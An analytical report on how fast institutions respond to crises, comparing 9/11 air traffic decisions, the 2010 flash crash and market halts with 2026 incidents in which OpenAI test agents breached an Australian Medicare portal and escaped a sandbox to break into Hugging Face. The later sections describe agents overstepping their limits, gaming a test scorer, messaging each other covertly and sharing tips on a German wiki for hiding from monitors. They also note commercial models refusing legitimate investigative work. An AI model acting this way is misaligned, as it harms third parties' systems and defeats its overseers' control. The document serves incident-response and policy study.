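Air traffic managers acted sooner. New York's control centre closed its airspace two minutes after the second crash. At 9:25 a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which would halt all take-offs. While executives discussed it, the Command Center "went ahead and ordered one anyway", according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. At 9:42, after television reported the crash at the Pentagon, the Command Center's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done before. The Commission's account of the decision mentions no prior approval from headquarters. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

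| Action | Who decided | Time after the second crash |
|---|---|---|
| Closing New York's airspace | Regional control centre | 2 minutes |
| Stopping take-offs nationwide | FAA Command Center | 22 minutes |
| Landing all aircraft | FAA Command Center | 39 minutes |
| FAA joins the Pentagon's conference call | Pentagon staff, after repeated attempts | 74 minutes |
| Permission to shoot reaches the northeast sector | Vice president, through NORAD | 88 minutes |

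These orders did not prevent any of the four crashes. All the hijacked aircraft had taken off before 9:00, and the hijackers controlled the last of them by about 9:28. But nobody knew at the time whether other aircraft had been hijacked, and clearing the airspace would have made any others much easier to spot.

Warning pilots to secure their cockpits would have been easier and had a better chance of helping. Within minutes of the second crash, managers in Boston asked the Command Center to send that warning to pilots across the country. The Commission found no evidence that the Command Center did. United Airlines sent its own warning, which reached United 93 at 9:24, about four minutes before the hijackers took over. A warning twenty minutes earlier might have given the crew time to prepare, though the one they received did not save them.

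Putting the FAA and the military on one call took 74 minutes, on a weekday morning when most of the people concerned were already at work. Better equipment and a tested list of phone numbers could have shortened that considerably, but someone would still have had to brief the participants and pass their decision down to the pilots. Governments probably cannot rely on a meeting of senior officials when harm is less than about half an hour away. If they have up to an hour or two, a meeting can help, provided the phone lines and list of participants are ready beforehand. These are rough estimates from one badly prepared response, but the times are far shorter than the weekend available for a bank rescue.

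### Giving an official authority in advance

When there is no time for a meeting, a government can rely on an official who was given authority in advance. Sliney came close to having such authority, and Arnold improvised something similar when he gave the instruction to launch first and get permission later. Formal authority would have helped most in Cleveland, where controllers understood the danger, had a practical proposal and believed they needed permission.

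The official needs control over whatever has to stop. The Command Center already directed air traffic throughout the country, so pilots and controllers recognised its order and knew how to follow it. No single office controlled the fighters. Soon after 10:40, Air National Guard pilots from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland joined the NORAD fighters over Washington. Their commander had received instructions by telephone through the Secret Service, which protects the president, and left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Two groups of armed aircraft were therefore flying over the capital under different rules, and there is no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew.

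The action should also be reversible, because early reports are often wrong. At 9:21 the FAA told air defence that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, 35 minutes after it had hit the North Tower. NORAD launched the Virginia fighters to intercept it. Confusion over the flight plan then sent them east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The false report did relatively little harm because the fighters could turn round. At about 10:30 the White House shelter was told of another hijacked aircraft, five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot. The aircraft was a medical helicopter, which a pilot would probably have recognised in time, but a crisis plan should not depend on that.

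A measurable trigger is desirable, but an official needs one less than a machine does. No rule written before 2001 would have specified two crashes and a missing airliner, yet managers at the Command Center could see that the combination was alarming. However, different people will judge the same situation differently, as Boston and Cleveland did. Exercises can reduce this problem and show whether officials understand their authority. The northeast sector's officers did not understand theirs when the order to shoot arrived.

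### How the flash crash happened

Even an official with full authority would have been too slow on 6 May 2010. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes their findings.

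Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from about $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. An earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken five hours, but this one took about twenty minutes.

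High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them. They also traded rapidly with each other, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and waiting orders to buy shrank to $58 million, about 1% of their level that morning.

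At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to Congress by the exchange's executive chairman, explains how the mechanism works. Many investors leave stop orders, which become active once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to activate the next stop order. If active stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points (about 0.6% that day), the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still change or cancel orders and place most kinds of new ones.

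The E-mini resumed trading near its low and rose almost 4% in three minutes. Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery and noted that the stock market, which had no such mechanism, went on falling. The exchange had an interest in this conclusion, but the regulators also judged that the pause had worked. The pause was probably not the only cause of the recovery, since by Duffy's own account several firms had started buying just before trading stopped. It also did not fully restore the market. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before.

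A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff needed time to check whether the data were wrong or some disaster had occurred. With so many buyers absent, the only quotes left for some orders were token ones that dealers had not expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

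Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses removed buyers that the market needed. The New York Stock Exchange had also slowed trading in some shares, and Duffy argued that this sent orders to thinner markets and made the falls worse. Market-wide halts were not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and by that time of day trading would have stopped only if it fell by 20%.

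The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash, and the final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Finding the cause took months, but the exchange could stop trading without knowing it because it only needed to know that the price was moving too fast.

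### Price limits and the halts of March 2020

Regulators extended automatic halts before the final report was published. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five minutes. Because this rule stopped trading only after the extreme trades had happened, American exchanges began to replace it in 2013 with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and wider at the start and end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

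The exchanges also made market-wide halts easier to trigger. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, as does a 13% fall, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On 16 March it stopped trading within seconds of the opening. The halts took effect as designed, and prices never fell far enough on those days to trigger the next level of halt. But the index ended three of the four days below the level at which trading had stopped, including a 12% loss on 16 March. It reached its low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced much broader support for lending. The 15-minute halts gave traders time to check prices and find cash, but could not change the bad news about the virus.

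This differs from the flash crash, when the fall came largely from the way trading programs interacted and a five-second pause was enough to interrupt them. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event.

### What automatic halts need, and how they fail

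An automatic halt needs a more exact trigger than an official does, because the rule has to work before anybody has interpreted the situation. Prices suit this purpose unusually well because exchanges record them continuously and everyone agrees on what a 7% fall means. A number that would separate a dangerous AI agent from one doing ordinary work is much harder to think of, so finding a trigger would be an early obstacle to any similar rule for AI systems.

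A trigger can also become outdated. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges agreed to stop trading if the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%. They later raised the threshold to 350 points, but the index rose faster. When the halt was first triggered, in October 1997, 350 points was less than 5%. The exchanges soon switched to percentages.

Even well-chosen thresholds produce false triggers. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent morning, limit up-limit down paused trading almost 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value these funds while some of the shares in them were not trading normally. A false trigger does little harm if trading resumes within minutes and investors can wait, but it would do more in a system people depend on continuously, such as a hospital network.

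The exchange had agreed authority over the E-mini pause because it wrote the rule, ran the market and could restart trading. Connected markets run by different operators have to halt together, or trading will move to whichever market stays open. Duffy therefore urged regulators to harmonise halts across markets.

Investors can also sell sooner because they anticipate a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5% or 6%, and those sales bring the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled a market in which investors disagree about the future, and found that a halt rule could increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach the threshold. This result is theoretical, and a review by American exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts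 of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm.

China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for fifteen minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. Because the thresholds were so close, investors who saw the first halt had good reason to expect the second. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the market closed within minutes of reopening from the first halt. It happened again on 7 January, when shares traded for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading.

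## The 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent

An AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website before dawn on 19 June 2026. Nobody in Australia noticed, whereas everyone watching the American markets on 6 May 2010 could see prices falling. The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days later, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox, and officials took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office. The agent did little damage, but news of a far more dangerous incident could have reached that office just as slowly.

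Outsiders can trace the timing of the response closely because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events based on these documents.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating without the usual safeguards of its public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the portal.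 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) dates the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

The agent found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in.

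These assurances came from OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, but the Australian government has announced nothing that contradicts them. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, officials had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or moved further into Services Australia's network, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures. The agent also accessed three other systems in June, according to a Guardian report cited in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

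Some security researchers doubt that the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site directed visitors to part of the server that required no login, so the agent may have followed the site's own directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this counted as a hack in the normal sense. However, OpenAI described the agent making the server run instructions and writing a file to it, which goes beyond following a link. Both accounts could be true if the agent reached the server without needing a login and then did more than an ordinary visitor would. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when the doubts arose, so outsiders could not check.

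The dispute matters for any prosecution, but much less for the response. An agent had taken actions on a government server that neither its developer nor the server's owner had authorised, and the owner needed to know about them.

### From the breach to the prime minister

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the AI platform. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not contact Australia for another 29 days.

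The email arrived in a Services Australia inbox for cyber security tip-offs from the public at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. It reported a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody monitored the inbox around the clock. Staff were supposed to check it daily, but they either skipped Thursday's check or missed the email. They found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

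Staff began their initial validation after the weekend, on Monday 14 September. That day, the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Repairs were already under way. Analysts at the agency's 24-hour operations centre investigated overnight, and the cyber security team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The same day, a report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency.

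The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which deal with wider consequences, did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, which would be around Saturday 19 September. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that he had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and how the company had given notice. ASD was helping with a forensic investigation into, among other things, which other government systems the agent had affected.

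The response clock therefore looks like this:

| Stage | Measured from and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's write-up, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Notification | Write-up to email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Recognition | Email to news reaching the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Convening and decision | Prime minister's office informed to public announcement and review on 24 September | About 5 days |
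| Execution | Email to repairs under way, by 14 September | About 4 days |

The division between detection and notification is approximate because OpenAI had written up the breach by a known date in August but may have found it earlier that month. Dating recognition also takes some judgement because technical staff knew by 15 September that the weakness was genuine, but the government began treating the breach as more than a technical problem only after the news reached senior officials.

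The stages also overlapped, and repairs started several days before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. Services Australia's technicians could fix their own server without a minister's permission, much as air traffic managers could ground aircraft on 11 September 2001 without waiting for the White House. The delay in telling senior officials mainly held up work that needed other agencies, such as checking for similar breaches elsewhere and demanding answers from OpenAI.

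### How much of the delay was OpenAI's

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days (90%) passed before OpenAI's email. OpenAI was responsible for much of that delay, but Services Australia could also have detected the intrusion. The agent was operating on the agency's server, and nobody there noticed for almost twelve weeks. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident.

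The first 54 days are more fairly seen as a shared failure, though OpenAI was more responsible. Only OpenAI knew what its agent had been asked to do, and it had chosen to give internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. Services Australia would have found it harder to interpret a visitor reading files on a statistics portal at five in the morning.

After the write-up on 12 August, OpenAI took 29 days to email the government, and officials took another nine to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the delay from that date. If it had sent the same email on 12 August and officials had handled it just as slowly, the prime minister's office would have known on 21 August, 29 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had kept its actual timetable and officials had escalated the email at once, the office would have known on 10 September,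 nine days earlier.

OpenAI has not defended the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, the company acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, apologised, and said it should have handled its response better. It described the breach as a new kind of cyber incident and offered to help develop ways for AI companies and governments to deal with others like it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the lesson was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

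Kwon's remark suggests that OpenAI waited because it wanted to be sure of the facts. It had some reason for caution while reviewing billions of runs, since a hasty warning could be wrong or omit other affected systems. But after those four weeks it sent only a five-paragraph email, which it could have sent sooner and followed with details. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so Orr was stating an intention rather than describing past conduct.

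OpenAI's choice of inbox is easier to defend. Security researchers who find a flaw in an organisation's website are normally expected to report it to the address provided for that purpose, as OpenAI did. However, researchers usually report a weakness that someone could exploit, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already exploited one. The company could have telephoned Services Australia or gone to a national agency. The Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* has an appendix on reporting cyber security incidents to the Australian government. Because OpenAI used the tip-off inbox, the first person to read its message would be someone whose job was to sort through possible bugs.

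OpenAI told the inquiry that it would now notify affected organisations immediately and send them regular updates. It is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring while it trains new models. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company will also set up an Australian task force. The government created its own task force and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms.

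### Why the warning stayed with technical staff

The government took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. The email went unread for about a day and a half, the weekend added two and a half days, and validation took another day. The longest delay was the final four days, after technical staff had confirmed the vulnerability and the Australian Cyber Security Centre had been told of it, although the unread email attracted the most ridicule.

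Albanese ordered a rapid review on the day of his announcement, to be run by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting requirements, escalation within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing law, and the security of government networks. The department worked with Services Australia, ASD, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, so several of the reviewers came from agencies whose performance was in question. This calls for some caution about how the review divides the blame, but it makes the review's criticisms of the government more credible.

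PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had well-designed and tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, if at all, so they did not consider its policy, regulatory and strategic implications early on.

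The tabled timeline shows how this can happen even when staff behave sensibly. A public tip-off inbox attracts mistaken and worthless reports, so Services Australia's team first checked whether the vulnerability existed. That check was needed before repairing the server but not before telling the National Cyber Security Coordinator, because OpenAI had already admitted in writing that its model had broken in. Staff only needed to confirm that the email was from OpenAI, which they could have done by phone on Friday afternoon.

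Australia's national crisis plans offered little help. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework assigns each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that AI incidents do not fit neatly into any listed hazard. The closest is a cyber incident, an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The cyber security minister leads the response to cyber incidents, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

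However, this gap cannot explain most of the nine days. The agent read non-public files and wrote to a government server, which affected confidentiality and integrity. The breach therefore met the existing definition of a cyber incident, and officials could have told the Coordinator on that basis. More likely, they judged that a minor event on a low-value website did not justify involving anyone senior, which was correct by the usual measures of a cyber incident.

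Those measures are poor at identifying warnings. PM&C concluded that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. A scale based on damage, like the American one for cyber incidents, will rank such an event near the bottom. An agency could avoid this by adding a rule that any report of an AI model acting without authorisation on a government system goes to the Coordinator the same day, however little harm the model has done. The rule would produce some unnecessary calls, but these reports are currently few enough for the Coordinator to handle.

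An earlier audit by the ANAO, the national audit office, had also found that Services Australia had an incident response plan but no timeline for escalating a response, no policy for managing security incidents and no defined approach to investigations, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. The ANAO recorded that the agency agreed to ten recommendations, but whatever it changed afterwards, it did not get the report of the breach to the Coordinator quickly.

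Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, emphasised a different part of the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him at the 10 November press conference as saying the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place" and that its agencies were among the best in the world. PM&C did praise the procedures for malicious attacks, but the finding about novelty is the one that matters for a future AI incident. Marles's audience could not yet read that finding, because the government had released the recommendations but not the findings.

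### What the 18 recommendations would change

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, 47 days after ordering the review. It said it had started work on them and would introduce AI legislation in 2027. The law would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies, including those that fail to report incidents to the government quickly.

Two recommendations deal with notification. The third is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting companies that disclose them. Australia already has "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information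 that an organisation volunteers about a cyberattack, and the government could offer AI companies similar protection.

The first recommendation is to strengthen contacts with AI developers, including through secondments and staff exchanges. This might have helped more in September than a legal duty, because a company that knows which official to call is less likely to write to a general inbox. The second recommendation is to keep encouraging AI companies to carry out research, training and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. The companies may gain leverage too, since a government that wants a company's investment has a reason to be lenient with it.

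PM&C wants technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and with the agencies that handle wider consequences. It also wants every agency that leads on a type of emergency to reassess its crisis plans, because AI could change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks. Reassessing these plans is sensible preparation for an incident in which AI makes a familiar emergency worse, such as a disease outbreak or a power failure. It is less clear that it would solve the problem at Services Australia, where the existing cyber plan already applied and the information still was not passed on.

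EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government still has to make most of the difficult choices, including how quickly companies would have to report, which near misses they would have to include, and which agency would receive the reports. PM&C's summary also sets no deadline for an agency to inform the Coordinator, though this part of the delay was entirely within the government's control.

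The most important of these choices is when the reporting deadline starts. Suppose Australia gave companies three days to report after becoming aware of an incident. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Worse, a company could comply by not looking very hard for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old runs, and a less thorough company might have had nothing to report.

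A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty alongside it. The government is considering obligations that could serve this purpose. According to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites, companies might have to maintain security controls throughout development, identify and manage serious risks from their models, and allow independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

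The eighth recommendation, on criminal law, could slow reporting. Under it, officials would consider penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, because AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. That is a fair point about deterrence, but a company that might face prosecution will want its lawyers to examine a report before sending it, which takes time. The government could reduce this conflict by treating a prompt report as evidence of reasonable steps and punishing concealment more severely than the original mistake.

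The proposed laws will not affect OpenAI's liability for the June breach. The government said in September that it would pursue criminal charges if possible, but by November it was clear that the company would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the same conduct would break the proposed laws.

### Whether faster escalation would have mattered

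Quicker escalation would not have prevented the breach or reduced what the agent took, because the agent had finished weeks before OpenAI noticed and, as far as anyone has found, had no continuing access. Only detection on 19 June could have stopped the intrusion, which seems to have lasted about an hour at most. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked and cut off the connection automatically or within minutes.

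The weakness would have been closed sooner if Services Australia had been told earlier. It stayed open for at least 87 days between the breach and the start of repairs. For about a month of that time, OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not. Criminals or foreign intelligence agencies could have found the same weakness and used it more destructively, though there is no evidence that they did.

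Faster escalation within government would have helped less. When Albanese spoke on 24 September, investigators were still working out which other systems the agent had reached. If Services Australia had called the Coordinator after reading the email, a wider search could have started on 11 September, and other governments could have checked their own systems sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

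The balance would change if an agent caused harm that kept growing. If the harm doubled every ten days, it would multiply by about 315 in the 83 days before notification, then nearly double in the government's nine days. A government worried about such harm should put most of its effort into making companies detect and report incidents. But if the harm doubled every day, the government's nine days alone would multiply it by 512. OpenAI has promised immediate notification in future. If it keeps that promise, the time an email waits in a government inbox could become the largest remaining delay.

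## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed

A much larger incident than the Medicare breach had prompted OpenAI to review its old test runs. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed within days and reported a crime, but neither company knew whose agents they were until 20 July.

### How the agents got out

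OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents could still fetch software packages through an internal store, and they escaped the sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that store.

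The nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents left messages for one another in the package store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

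Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for another way to pass. Within four hours they found a way to generate the right answers, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

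OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation in its first public statement, saying that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR's account is probably more accurate because it draws on the agents' own messages and reasoning, although some agents were indeed looking for solutions.

The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these and weaknesses in how the platform processes uploaded datasets to run commands on 41 of its data-processing servers and download four private collections of code. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on one server. An unreleased research model did most of this. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public but which was running with reduced safeguards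 in this case.

### Three alerts before OpenAI understood

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | First security alert; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Second alert, after the package store fails; OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
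| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | Third alert; OpenAI starts shutting the tests down |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

OpenAI staff first saw signs of the problem about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Stopping it might well have prevented the breach two weeks later.

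They took the second alert more seriously because agents had by then gained administrator control of the store. However, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The repairs closed the route the agents had used, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

Agents triggered the third alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, in activity unrelated to Hugging Face. This time staff began shutting down the tests five and a half hours later. OpenAI could therefore act quickly once it recognised a serious incident, as Services Australia did when it repaired its Medicare server. Most of the avoidable delay came earlier, while staff treated each alert as an ordinary security problem.

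Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company then changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down. OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its platform. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so part of the decline in activity may have been luck.

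Safety measures on commercial AI models also hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would normally take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. AI companies could easily approve such access in advance for organisations likely to need it.

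### What the government knew

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed that name. Someone with access to both companies' records might have linked the attack to OpenAI before 20 July.

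Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). At that point, Hugging Face could have told the FBI only that the attacker was an unknown AI system. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

| Stage | Time from the start of the intrusion on 11 July |
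|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects it | Probably 2 days |
| Law enforcement hears of it | At most 5 days |
| Both companies understand the cause | 9 days |
| OpenAI tells the public | 10 days |
| Federal agencies convene and decide on a response | Not publicly known |

After the announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The public record does not show what CISA, the NSA or the NSC did before then, or when OpenAI first told any part of the federal government. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee were still requesting a briefing on 31 July, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic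 congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any agency. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply "names none".

Faster notification alone would not have let officials stop the attack. If Hugging Face had called the FBI when the agents ran their first command, at about noon on Saturday in Washington, officials would have had about 13 hours before the agents gained administrator access in several places, at roughly 1 a.m. on Sunday. Officials can meet in that time, but they would also have needed to know that OpenAI was running the agents, and OpenAI did not know this itself.

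Most of the dates before 7 July and after 13 July come from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and METR did not check OpenAI's account of its response. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but stood by its conclusions. A government investigator with legal powers would not have to weigh that risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

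### The German wiki and Wikimedia

The other incidents took much longer to come out. From May, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone can edit, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that outside researchers connected with the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale found the activity in late August. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

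The site's volunteer moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. The moderators had noticed something wrong but had little reason to suspect an AI laboratory. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says the researchers also reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI. If they are right that OpenAI's staff shut the agents down, some employees probably knew about the activity by about July.

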